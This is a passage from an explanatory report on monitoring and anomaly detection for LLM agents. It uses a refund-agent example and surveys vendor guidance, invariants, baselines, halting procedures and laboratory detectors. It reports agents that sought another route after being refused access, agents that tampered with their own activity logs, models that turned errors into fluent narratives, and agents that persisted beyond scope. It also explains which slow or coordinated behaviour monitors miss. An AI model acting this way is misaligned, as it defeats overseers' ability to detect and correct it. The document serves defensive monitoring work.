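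Even when a tool returns an error, nobody may notice it. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system and counted at least 28 occasions when an error signal never reached a person in a form they could act on. In the most dangerous type, the model turned the error into fluent text for the user. A monitor should therefore read the error status from the tool's result and ignore the agent's account of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in most of them, the trace already held evidence that would have stopped the run, but no agent used it. This is another reason to have a monitor outside the agents.

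### Across many runs

Manglik, Chatrath and Xue point out in *Insights Generator* that a single trace shows the circumstances of one run but not what the agent does systematically. In a developer guide, OpenAI suggests reducing each trace to a compact record and grouping the records to find recurring patterns. Its example records have fields for loop count, retry count and error code. The refund agent's records would also need the payment's destination, because the misdirected refunds match the correct ones on all three fields.

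A refund is a privileged action, but the shop's agent issues refunds to thousands of unrelated customers a day, so counting refunds doesn't help. Counting works for actions that the agent should rarely need, such as changing the email address on an account. If the agent normally changes three addresses a day and one day changes forty, for customers with no order or product in common, someone should review those forty changes. Refunds to a card other than the original are also rare enough to count. To find them, the monitor has to compare each refund's destination with the order's payment method.

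A recurring parameter value is a typical sign of deliberate abuse. An attacker who discovers that an agent will change anyone's email address may point many accounts at one inbox, and a thief might collect fifteen customers' refunds on a single card. This signal would not reveal the shop's fault in ordinary use, though, because a hundred customers would name a hundred different cards.

Suppose the payment service refuses to send $989.70 to a customer's Mastercard, and the agent then sends the same amount to the same card with its goodwill-payment tool. A loop detector would not connect the two calls because their signatures differ. To connect them, the monitor has to match the order, the amount and the destination. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, described to The Indian Express a real case in which an OpenAI agent collecting public data was refused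 access to an Australian Medicare website and tried another way in. He argued that the monitoring system should have treated this as a red flag.

But changing course after a refusal is often correct. The checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote return a reason when they block a call, so that the agent can find a permitted alternative. If the refund agent responds to a refusal by returning the money to the customer's gift card, the destination has changed and the monitor should let the payment through.

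Growth in permissions can be harder to notice because each step is small. The refund agent might start with refunds up to $200, then handle larger ones during a busy week, and later begin waiving return deadlines. To detect this, the monitor can compare the tools, types of record and amounts that the agent used each week with the list the shop approved at launch. If it compared them with the previous month's use instead, each step would look normal.

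### Reversals, complaints and reconciliation

Relying on late signals delays detection, but these signals come from people and systems other than the agent. Their usefulness depends on whom the error harms. Customers will complain or go to their bank if a refund never arrives, but not if it reaches the card they asked for, even when sending it there was a mistake.

The remaining check is reconciliation, in which the accounts department matches payments against orders. If staff compare only the amounts, the refund passes because it equals the tablet's price of $989.70. Staff find the error if they match by payment method, because the refund went to a card that was not used to buy the tablet.

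### Invariants

Unlike a baseline, an invariant does not depend on the agent's past behaviour. For the refund agent, one invariant is that money goes only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. Another is that the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid. A third is that every refund in the payment ledger has a matching tool call in some trace.

Learning such rules from past traffic may not work, because a rule-mining program keeps only conditions that held in every example. If 1% of the shop's past refunds went to the wrong card, the program discards the condition "the destination is the original payment method or a gift card on file", which would have revealed the fault.

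*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compared learned rules with exact invariants on errors that are not visible in the response. In a typical case, an agent asks a database how many records meet two conditions, but the request misnames one condition and the database ignores it, so the agent gets a plausible number that is too high. Of 15 public research databases, 11 had at least one silent fault, and the worst count was 691 times too large.

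The invariant they used for counts is simple arithmetic:

N(A and B) + N(A but not B) = N(A)

Suppose a customer has received five items and returned two. If the refund agent asks how many delivered items the customer has not returned, the answer should be three, which adds up to five with the two returned items. If the order system ignores the condition about returns, it gives five for both the returned and the unreturned items, which adds up to ten instead of five. The monitor sends the extra queries itself, so the check doesn't depend on the agent noticing the error.

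The learned rules did worse than chance, flagging 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the sound ones. Without protection, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs. When the software around the agent withheld any count that broke an invariant, this rate fell to 1.7%, and for three versions of GPT-5.6 it fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. A warning alone only lowered the open models' rate to 70.1%. But when counts were withheld, the agents usually answered that they could not determine the count, and the open models' correct answers under faults dropped from 16.4% to 2.4%.

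Invariants cannot detect a fault that keeps them true. Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault after finalizing their method, and the share of wrong answers on these fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. One of the new faults inflated the counts, but they still added up. Likewise, an invariant on refund destinations cannot detect a refund for goods the customer never returned.

An invariant can also misstate the policy. Reddy and colleagues turned airline rules into checks that compared each proposed change with the booking database. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but the baggage check blocked 42, of which only two were real violations. A faulty check repeats its mistake just as a faulty agent does, so someone has to review what it blocks. The cancellation check was still useful. In one task, a simulated customer lied to obtain a cancellation, and agents with the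 checks handled it correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, compared with at most 1 of 16 without them.

Some of the work of writing invariants can be automated. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents a tool that extracts rules from an agent's own prompt and checks traces against them. The tool could catch a refund agent ignoring a rule in its prompt, but not breaking a rule the shop forgot to include. Some policies also can't be reduced to an automated check. A program can determine from the records whether a card is the original one, but it can't decide whether a disappointed customer deserves a goodwill payment.

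### How much sound runs vary

Where the shop has no invariant, the monitor has to judge whether a run is unusual, and sound runs differ from each other too. In April 2026, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this by giving six models 19 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and sending emails, ten times each. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. The study uses two scores, which run from 0 to 1 and average over pairs of runs of the same task:

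- Tool sequence similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)
- Argument consistency = (parameter values that the two runs share at a given step) / (all distinct parameter values that either run uses at that step)

For example, one refund run might look up the customer, the order and the policy before paying, while another skips the policy lookup. The sequences differ by one call and the longer one has four, so their similarity is 0.75. If two refund calls have the same order number and amount but different destinations, they share two of four distinct values, so their consistency is 0.5.

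Agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average tool sequence similarity of 0.87, but they varied the arguments more, with an average argument consistency of 0.69. Vague requests lowered argument consistency to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear ones. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar parameter value would therefore raise many false alarms.

When a model's runs of a task were most alike in the order of their tool calls, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less alike. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with success, and Yagubyan concluded that variation in arguments is benign. That is plausible for search phrases and date formats, but a change in a payment's destination could send money to the wrong account. Yagubyan also suggests comparing only the first two calls with a reference run, since 60% of divergences began there. This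 check would miss wrong refunds by the refund agent, because its first two calls look up the customer and the order, and both are correct even when the refund is wrong.

A conference abstract from Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports on 656 runs of Claude models. The number, order and variety of tool calls revealed misbehaviour without false positives on well-defined tasks. But 30% of the misaligned runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs.

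### Searching for a known behaviour

Once the shop suspects a particular error, it can search old traces for it. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such searches and applies it to 252,557 recorded sessions of coding and general-purpose agents. A user describes an unwanted behaviour, a program scans the traces for moments that might fit, and a cheap model reads only those candidates. An average search scanned about 128,000 sessions and passed 706 candidates to the model. Within a limit of 10 million tokens, this method found 57 confirmed sessions on average, compared with 37 for a keyword search and 17 when the model read sessions directly. Two human reviewers both confirmed the behaviour in 84 of 100 sampled cases.

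The system's catalogue of 28 behaviours includes retrying unchanged after a failure, persisting after a user refuses, working outside the requested scope, and sending duplicate requests while the first is pending. The study doesn't show how common these are, because each search stops at 50 examples by default. Min and colleagues report that nine models responded well only 26.7% of the time, but they tested the models at points where another agent had already gone wrong.

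A search rule can miss the worst errors, those the agent never corrected. One search looked for sessions in which an agent installed a software package but did not add it to the project's list of dependencies. The first rule required the agent to have edited that list later, which favoured sessions where the agent eventually corrected the omission. It matched 3 sessions, and a revised rule without this requirement matched 32.

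### Four behaviours that monitors tend to miss

Arora told The Indian Express that current monitors are particularly likely to miss four kinds of behaviour, including slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to trigger an alarm. If someone asks the refund agent once a day to pay the same disallowed card, each run contains one refusal, well below any loop threshold. The monitor can detect this if it stores refusals by card and order and adds them up across runs, as Page's test does with errors.

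Coordination between agents may be visible only when their actions are viewed together. Suppose one agent adds a new card to a customer's profile and another sends a refund to it. Both actions are routine, and connecting them requires logs that identify customers and cards in the same way. Coordination is difficult to find even with all the traces in one place. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues hid six requests that together served a harmful biological purpose among about 600 harmless ones. A model that judged each trace separately scored close to zero at picking out the six, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A system that first grouped related traces scored 0.142, which is still poor. Arora noted that if the agents belong to different companies, no single company has the full record.

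An agent that edits its own activity logs can defeat every signal that relies on them. Arora cited an investigation involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation found that about one in five of the agents involved had tried to tamper with their logs. The shop can guard against this with a payment ledger that the agent cannot change. Comparing the ledger with the logs would reveal any refund that has no logged tool call or went to a different destination from the one logged.

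The refund fault is an example of the last behaviour, using an authorized tool for a purpose that nobody intended. The agent already has permission to use the refund tool, and its calls succeed. An invariant can catch the first wrong refund only if someone has specified where refunds may go. Arora likewise said that monitoring in general can be only as good as the boundary it checks against. If the shop's written policy is only "refund eligible customers promptly", the monitor has nothing to compare the destination with.

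## How anomaly detection is set up for agents

To catch the refund fault, the shop has to decide whose credentials the agent uses, what its traces contain, what counts as normal and who may switch the agent off. Google and Amazon sell tools for monitoring agents and publish detailed advice on these decisions. The documents discussed here show what builders recommend, but they include no detection rates, so they are not evidence that the recommended set-up works.

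In *A Survey on AgentOps*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide the work into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution. They warn that an agent can go wrong along the way and still complete its task, as the refund agent does.

### Identity and traces

The refund agent needs its own credential. If it shares one with the booking agent, the payment service's log won't show which agent acted, and withdrawing the credential stops both. *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a paper from the security vendor Exabeam, describes this problem of logs that record an action but not the agent that took it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends in its guidance for financial companies that agents have their own identities in addition to the usual role-based permissions.

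Google made agent identities generally available in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). An agent with one can act as itself or on behalf of a user. For refunds, the log should record both the agent and the customer. If it records only the agent, it is hard to recognize a confused deputy, meaning an agent that someone has induced to misuse its authority.

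Separate identities also let operators review each agent's permissions. Google Cloud's *Choose the services to enable* lists a service that looks for agents with excessive permissions. The service might find a refund agent that can delete customer records. It would help less with the misdirected refunds, because the agent needs the permission it is misusing.

The next step is to record traces in a format that every system involved can read. OpenTelemetry and OpenInference offer competing formats, and *Observability, Debugging & Robustness*, an online survey of the field, finds no consensus on what a complete set of records contains. AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* recommends tracing reasoning steps, tool calls, memory operations and handoffs between agents, and carrying the trace's context across every service. If the payment service stores the trace's identifier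 with each payment, the accounts department can go straight from a suspicious payment to the conversation behind it, instead of matching the two by amount and time.

In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that the software frameworks companies use to build agents do not consistently generate the records needed for monitoring. In June 2026, Google turned on tracing by default for newly deployed agents built with its development kit, but recording prompts and responses remained a separate choice. The shop should check what its traces contain before launch, because it can't add missing fields to the records of past refunds.

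### What to compare

A monitor can compare runs, agents, users or kinds of action, and the choice largely determines which faults it can find.

| Unit of comparison | An anomaly it would reveal | Does it reveal the misdirected refunds? |
|---|---|---|
| One run against the agent's other runs | 200 tool calls instead of 5 | No, each run looks ordinary |
| One agent against its own past | Twice as many refunds as last week | No, the number of refunds is the same |
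| One agent against others of its class | Far more customer records read than its peers read | Only if the others do not share the fault |
| One user against that user's past | An employee's account active at 3 a.m. | No, each customer asks once |
| One kind of action across all runs | More refunds to cards not used for the order | Yes |

The example of 200 tool calls comes from Pillar Security's *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection*, which recommends a baseline for each agent and each class of agent. The class baseline is useful for short-lived agents because, as Exabeam points out, an agent that exists for only one job ends before it builds up a history. SecureAuth's *Anomalies* describes a product that scores activity against each user's own history, including their normal working hours. That suits employees who use agents every day better than it suits a shop's customers, who may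 ask for a refund once a year.

### Learning a baseline and setting thresholds

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting data for two to four weeks before relying on a baseline. Its suggested metrics include the number of reasoning steps an agent takes and how often it selects each tool, hands a case to a person and completes its task. For the refund agent, that period covers 140,000 to 280,000 requests, which is enough to estimate an average, but only two to four Mondays and probably no Christmas. If the agent has misdirected refunds since launch, the baseline also includes 1,400 to 2,800 of those errors.

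AWS prefers alert thresholds in the form of bands learned from the data to fixed limits. If the shop normally handles 100 requests an hour at night, 500 would fall outside the band for that time but would not exceed a fixed limit set for busy afternoons. AWS also argues that fixed limits miss gradual changes, such as a slowly rising rate of handoffs to staff.

The refund fault could lower the rate of handoffs. Suppose a sound agent passes 5% of requests to staff, or 500 a day, including every customer who insists on a refund to a disallowed card. When the fault begins, the agent refunds those customers itself, and handoffs drop to 400 a day. The drop is more than four times the normal day-to-day variation, so a band with a lower edge would reveal the fault within about a day. An alarm that reacts only to increases would miss it, and a manager might welcome the drop as a sign that the agent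 needs less help.

AWS distinguishes three kinds of drift, because each calls for a different remedy:

- **Data drift** is a change in the inputs. In January, more people return gifts that somebody else paid for. The agent may be working correctly, and the shop should adjust its expectations.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. If the shop changes its policy to forbid refunds to gift cards, an agent that still follows the old policy is now wrong. Its behaviour is identical to last week's, so a baseline reveals nothing.
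- **Performance drift** is a fall in the quality of the output, perhaps after a model update. The shop should fix the agent or return to the earlier version.

### Google's three layers

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that combines cheap statistics with review by a language model. It reads an agent's logs and traces and processes them in three layers:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for outliers and thin out the ordinary sessions (Google's word for runs).
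2. A language model reads each flagged session, decides whether it is a threat and explains the decision in words.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls in the session, including their parameters.

Google's API reference, *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . monitoredAgents . analyzedSessions*, lists the results for each session. Each detector that fires returns a severity, an explanation, recommendations and a probability that the finding is a real anomaly. According to Google Cloud, the record in Google's security console also includes an overall confidence score from 0 to 1 and links to the relevant parts of the trace.

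This design saves money because the language model reads only a fraction of the traffic. The weakness is that the first layer must flag an error as unusual before the language model examines it. Suppose the first layer passes on 2% of the shop's runs, or 200 a day, and the misdirected refunds look as ordinary as the rest. The language model then reads two of the hundred wrong refunds a day. On average, it reaches the first after twelve hours, when the agent has already made about fifty. The service requires logs that include prompts and responses, so the model may recognize the error, but only if the prompt or conversation shows where refunds may go.

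The analysis runs asynchronously, so customers do not wait for it and an outage in the monitor does not stop refunds. The model can also read a whole session before judging it, whereas an inline check has to decide before the later steps happen. But the money has already gone by the time the service flags a refund. Google Cloud announced that the product detects suspicious behaviour "in real time". The overview's term, "near real-time", is more accurate for a service that works from logs, but the overview does not give the delay in seconds or minutes.

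Four of the five fault categories come from a list of security threats to agents published by OWASP, an organization that catalogues software vulnerabilities:

- **Tool misuse** includes dangerous combinations of tools and manipulated parameters.
- **Identity and privilege abuse** includes the confused deputy, the closest match for the refund fault.
- **Cascading failures** include endless loops and agents that alternate between retries.
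- **Rogue agents** abandon their role or depart from their instructions.
- **Resource exhaustion**, Google's addition, covers runaway use of computing power, tokens or network capacity.

These categories are aimed mainly at attacks and runaway behaviour. An agent that has misread the refund policy might count as departing from its instructions, but it is not under attack or using extra resources.

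In September 2026, companies still had to request access to the service through a form. Google Cloud's release notes up to 23 November do not list its release. The agent must run on Google's own runtime and use version 1.2 or later of Google's Python development kit, and the agent's logs must be stored in a US region, so a European shop that has to keep customer conversations in Europe could not use the service.

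Google's service automatically recognizes eligible agents but analyzes nothing until someone enables it. Ineligible agents do not appear in Google's list, so an organization that relies on the list to find its unmonitored agents will miss them. Exabeam warns that developers may also deploy agents without telling the security team. The organization therefore needs its own inventory to compare with Google's list.

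### Grouping alerts and assigning an owner

Google's summary of results groups flagged sessions by agent and severity, and covers the last three days unless the user chooses another period. Each session counts once, under the highest severity that any detector gave it. A hundred sessions with misdirected refunds therefore stay at low severity if the detectors rate each one low, and someone who filters for critical findings won't see them.

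The shop could still find the pattern itself by grouping the flagged sessions by refund destination. It could then assign each group a severity, since one refund to the wrong card is minor but a hundred with the same cause are a good reason to stop the agent.

AWS recommends sending performance anomalies to an automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to a person, and security anomalies to immediate escalation. This keeps alerts about slow responses from obscuring urgent warnings, but it requires someone to classify the fault before investigating it. The misdirected refunds would probably count as behavioural and wait for a reviewer, even though the shop is losing money.

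Each kind of alert needs an owner. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends written instructions for each type of anomaly, with problems caused by the agent going to developers and infrastructure problems going to operations staff. A developer may not know the refund policy well enough to tell whether a payment is wrong, so refund alerts should go to someone who knows the policy and has the authority to stop the agent, with a deputy for when that person is off duty.

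The owner also has to find the step that caused the error. Wang and colleagues cite a definition that makes this precise. Let σ be the record of a run and f(σ) equal 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i corrected. Step i is the anomalous step if

f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1

In a misdirected refund, correcting the destination in the refund call is enough to make the run succeed, so that call is the anomalous step. But this definition works only if someone can compute f, which is 1 when a run succeeds. A system that counts every satisfied customer as a success would set f to 1 for the faulty run and find no anomalous step.

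### Halting, keeping evidence and restarting

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* sets out an automatic sequence for isolating an agent when an anomaly exceeds a chosen severity:

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke its permissions by attaching a rule that denies everything.
3. Notify other workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a fallback.

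Taking the snapshot before stopping the agent preserves evidence that might otherwise be lost. If the snapshot takes two minutes, the refund agent handles about 14 more requests, with a one-in-seven chance of another wrong refund among them. That risk is small, but an agent deleting records could do much more damage in two minutes.

Revoking the permissions matters because someone could otherwise restart the agent with the same identity and permissions, so AWS warns against halting only the process. The snapshot also gives investigators evidence that does not depend on the agent's own logs, which the agent might have altered. The pending operations are particularly important for the shop because a refund already on its way to the bank may still go through after the halt.

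AWS says that this process should isolate an agent within minutes of detection, whereas waiting for a person can leave it running for hours. Those minutes don't include the time between the first wrong action and its detection. If the monitor takes 2.4 hours to detect the refund fault and isolation takes ten minutes, nearly all of the exposure comes before the alert.

AWS recommends requiring approval from more than one person to restart an agent. The shop should also correct the cause and add the misdirected refunds to its tests. If it restarted the agent with the same prompt, the agent would seem to work for a while, since 99 of every 100 refunds were correct before the halt. AWS also advises rehearsing the whole procedure every quarter. A rehearsal would show, for instance, whether anyone is available to handle 417 requests an hour while the agent is off.

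### Matching the control to the action

Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, according to Partnership on AI, so applying every control to every action would be wasteful. Its framework is based on the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and the agent's affordances, which are what its design allows it to do, such as choosing and combining tools freely or keeping a memory between sessions. The framework focuses on levels 3 to 5 of an autonomy scale, where agents act on their own over several steps.

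The refund agent can access financial data and makes payments, which puts it in the high-stakes and irreversible categories. Its fixed set of tools counts as constrained, but adding a memory that persists across customers would change that. The shop can also apply the framework to single actions. It can review order lookups afterward because they change nothing, but it should check a refund before sending the money.

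The argument is sensible, though it is based on experience in safety-critical industries rather than trials with agents. Another part of the argument is that detection should be layered, because no single control catches every failure. The table compares three arrangements for the refund fault, assuming that the monitor checks every refund immediately and raises an alert after 2.4 hours, as in the best case for Page's test.

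| Arrangement | Delay before the halt or block | Main costs | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline check of the destination | None | A short wait for every customer; good refunds blocked if the rule is wrong | 0 |
| Asynchronous monitoring, with a person who halts the agent 14 hours after the alert | 16.4 hours | Grading traces; staff time | About 68 |
| Asynchronous monitoring, with a circuit breaker that acts within ten minutes | 2.6 hours | Grading traces; halts caused by false alarms | About 11 |

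The inline check is clearly best for this fault, but it works only because someone thought of the rule. Srikumar argues more generally in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints depend on people predicting failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they can't predict.

At one false alarm per hundred days, the circuit breaker halts an agent that is working correctly three or four times a year. If each halt lasts an hour, roughly 1,500 customers a year have to wait for a member of staff. Most shops would probably accept that for an agent that handles payments, but not for one that only drafts replies.

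Inline checks can also use a language model. In June 2026, Google introduced a preview of policies that a model applies to each proposed tool call. A company writes its rule in plain English, such as a financial limit, and the policy engine also checks whether the call matches what the user wants. The intent check would not stop the Mastercard refund, because the customer did want her money on that card, but a written rule could. However, a model may misread a rule, and each evaluation adds delay and uses tokens, both of which Google began reporting as metrics in August. The shop should use code for checks that take only a few lines, such as comparing two card numbers.

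Google's policies also have a dry-run mode, which records what a policy would have blocked but lets it through. This is a good way to test any inline check. A week in dry-run mode might have exposed the faulty baggage check that Reddy and colleagues found.

### A configuration for the refund agent

A small configuration can combine these controls. The figures below assume an average refund of $60, so the agent normally pays out about $25,000 an hour.

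```
AGENT            refund-agent
  uses its own credential
  records its version number in every trace

INVARIANT        check before every refund
  destination is the original payment method
    or a gift card on file
  otherwise: block the refund, tell the agent why

CROSS-RUN ALERT  update after every run
  count runs in which the invariant blocked a refund
  Page's test: normal rate 0.1%, faulty rate 0.3%,
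    threshold 13.8
  send to: refunds manager, or deputy out of hours

SPENDING LIMIT   check before every refund
  at most $40,000 in any 60 minutes

HALT RULE
  when: a refund would exceed the spending limit,
    or nobody answers the alert within 15 minutes
  do: save evidence, withdraw the credential,
    send new requests to staff
  restart: two people must approve
```

If the agent starts accepting disallowed cards, the invariant blocks every attempt. The alert follows after about 3.7 hours and 15 blocked refunds. Although no money has been misdirected, the alert is useful because whatever made the agent misread this rule may also have made it misread others that have no invariant.

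The spending limit guards against faults that nobody foresaw. Suppose a software change makes the agent pay every refund twice. Spending doubles to $50,000 an hour, and the total for the past 60 minutes reaches the limit after 36 minutes, by which time the agent has overpaid $15,000. A second invariant, that refunds on an order never exceed the price paid, would have stopped the first duplicate. The limit is a crude fallback for faults that no such rule covers. It would not detect misdirected refunds, because they leave the total unchanged, and it might halt an agent that is working correctly on the busiest day after Christmas unless someone raised the limit beforehand.

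The halt rule gives the refunds manager a chance to dismiss a false alarm, but still stops the agent if nobody responds. In the earlier example of an alert on a Friday evening, the agent made 58 wrong refunds before someone responded. If the rule had stopped it after fifteen minutes, it would have made about one.

### Renewing the baseline after an update

A baseline describes the normal behaviour of a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. Suppose the refund agent normally makes four tool calls per refund, and a new model also rereads the order before paying, for a total of five. Every run now differs from the baseline, although the extra call may be an improvement. If the shop silences the alerts and learns a new baseline from the new model's traffic, the monitor will treat any fault introduced by the update as normal.

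Such updates are frequent. Google released three versions of its Gemini Flash model for general use between 21 July and 2 September 2026. The first, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ignores custom values for temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A shop that had set a low temperature to make its agent more consistent would have lost that setting without an error message. In June, Google also changed the default model that generates memories in its memory service, so an agent's memories could change even if the shop had not changed the agent.

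AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends giving the agent test cases on a schedule to catch changes of this kind. Every night, the shop could send the same fifty refund requests, including several for disallowed cards, to a copy of the agent that cannot make real payments. Because the requests stay the same, a shift in the results is more likely to come from the agent than from the customers.

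Normal behaviour also changes between updates, and AWS advises renewing baselines weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually make every day look anomalous. But frequent renewal can conceal a slow fault. Suppose the shop compares each week with the one before and raises an alert when errors rise by at least half. A fault that grows by 20% a week goes from 10 wrong refunds a day to 100 in about thirteen weeks without setting off the alert. The shop can catch such a fault by also comparing each week with a fixed reference period that staff have checked by hand. Invariants need renewing only if the policy changes.

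Staged release, also known as canary release, limits exposure to a new version by giving it only a small share of the traffic at first. In May 2026, Google added a preview feature that lets a company split traffic between fixed versions of an agent. The old version still handles most requests and provides an up-to-date baseline. If requests to return gifts increase in January, both versions receive more of them, so a difference between the versions is probably due to the update.

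Suppose an update introduces the 1% refund fault, the shop has no inline check, and 5% of requests go to the new version. That version handles 500 requests a day and makes five wrong refunds. Page's test still needs about 980 transactions, so the alarm comes after two days instead of 2.4 hours, and after the same ten wrong refunds. The benefit comes from every delay other than the statistical one:

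| Extra delay | Additional wrong refunds at full release | Additional wrong refunds at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours before anyone reads the alert | 58 | 3 |
| Three days before accounts confirm the errors | 300 | 15 |

The monitor must keep a separate tally for each version. If it pools them, the overall error rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.145%, which is too low for Page's test to build up evidence, even when the shop has tuned the test to a 0.3% fault. The configuration therefore records the version number in every trace.

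A staged release can also end before a rare fault appears. In two days at 5% of traffic, the new version handles 1,000 requests. If one request in 5,000 triggers a fault on average, there is an 82% chance that none of those 1,000 will trigger it. After full release, the agent would make that error about twice a day.

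## Laboratory tests of anomaly detectors

Google's and Amazon's documents explain how to set up a detector but not how many faults it catches. Researchers can measure this in a laboratory, where they know which runs are faulty. They usually report recall, the share of faulty runs that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged runs that are faulty. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

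### Learning what sound runs look like

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns an agent's usual tool calls from records of normal runs. It works out which tools normally come before which others and splits each run into short chains of calls. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each chain occurs. In a simulated clinic, for example, the agent sends patients to orthopaedics when they have knee or arm pain. The detector flags a run if the calls come in an unfamiliar order, or in a familiar order under the wrong conditions, as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

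The test of TraceAegis used two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing, with 1,300 sound and 300 faulty runs each. Half of the faulty runs had unfamiliar sequences of tool calls, and the other half had familiar sequences with small changes to the request or to a tool's response. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the faulty clinic runs and 93% of the faulty purchasing runs. When DeepSeek-V3 judged the runs directly, without TraceAegis, it caught 78% and 76%.

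The published figures imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of sound clinic runs and 7% of sound purchasing runs. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, it flagged 36% of the sound clinic runs, so the best results may not carry over to a cheaper model. TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 sequences that a technology company's security testers had tampered with.

This design suits the refund fault better than most designs do, because it could learn that a refund normally goes to the payment method used for the order. But if the agent has misdirected refunds since launch, the model may summarize the condition as "any card on the customer's profile". Errors in the learned order of tools would also be permanent, because new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove them.

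Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network on 5,752 correct runs. One part of the network measures how well the steps fit the task. Another part reconstructs the sequence of steps, and does so poorly when the sequence is unusual. For the test, GPT-5 made correct runs faulty by inserting one to three wrong steps, such as closing the music app while looking up new songs.

Trajectory Guard caught 91% of these runs with a precision of 94%, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the sound runs. Its F1 score was 0.92, compared with at most 0.69 for standard outlier detectors and 0.95 for the best language-model judge. But it was faster than the judges, taking 32 milliseconds per run while they took more than half a second. These are computing times; Advani did not measure detection delay.

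Advani also tested the detector on 3,802 faulty runs from a security benchmark, where it flagged 86%, and on 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems, where it flagged 92%. Neither set contained any fault-free runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

An inserted step is also much easier to notice than a misdirected refund, which changes only one value.

### Finding the faulty step

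The detector in *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also has to identify the first faulty step. The software can then stop the agent before its next step, go back to the point before the error and try again. The detector is a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained it on 90% of a set of 63,484 runs and kept the rest for testing.

Half of these runs were sound. A language model made the other half by putting an error into one step of a sound run and then continuing the run as if the agent had made that error. In some of the altered runs the agent failed its task, in some it wasted steps, and in others it carried on when it should have stopped.

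TrajAD had a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%, which on this balanced test set means that it misjudged about 17% of runs. It identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, while four untrained models of similar size did so in less than 10%. When trained without any household-robot tasks and then tested on them, it still detected faults about as well, but identified the step in only 38% of cases. The experiments did not compare it with large commercial models, and did not measure the delay before a halt or whether returning to an earlier step helped.

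Scores for finding the faulty step can be misleading because a model can guess the step. In preliminary tests, models scored around 71.5%, often by picking the right step number without identifying the error, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues also required them to reproduce the faulty content. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. But the rule did little better than chance on failures where they could confirm the decisive step by replaying the run.

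Naagarajan and Streif also tested detectors on simulated airline and retail customer service, where an agent can fail without any error message. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance of the model's internal activations from those in sound runs | 0.79 |
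| Counting steps | 0.72 |
| Detecting repeated cycles of calls | 0.67 |
| Detecting rare patterns of calls | 0.62 |
| Asking a language model whether the run succeeded | 0.43 |

Counting steps worked better than two methods designed to detect anomalies in agents' runs. Detection based on the model's internal activations did best, but a shop that rents a commercial model usually can't read them. The score for this method also fell to 0.62 on failures without a tool error. Most of the failures were unlike the refund fault. Only 11% involved a confirmed harmful action, and in the rest the agent typically gave up and handed the customer to a person.

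*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* is unusual in measuring detection delay. Its experiments injected faults into live runs at known steps. One check compared each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It caught 46% of the injected corruptions, nearly all within one step, and flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs.

The same study tested returning the agent to an earlier step, as TrajAD is meant to do. After an alarm, the agent went back to the last step where it had gathered facts and continued from there. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again. But the study's statistical monitor worked only on the model it was calibrated for. On a different model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs until the researcher recalibrated it.

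### Checking an action before it runs

Inline checks suit faults that software can verify. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, looked for such faults in coding agents, which often act on false assumptions, for example by opening a file that does not exist. In 4,398 recorded runs with 120,801 tool calls, they confirmed that 9,595 calls rested on a false assumption. Over 85% of these assumptions were about files and folders (43%) or about which Python packages or functions were available (42%).

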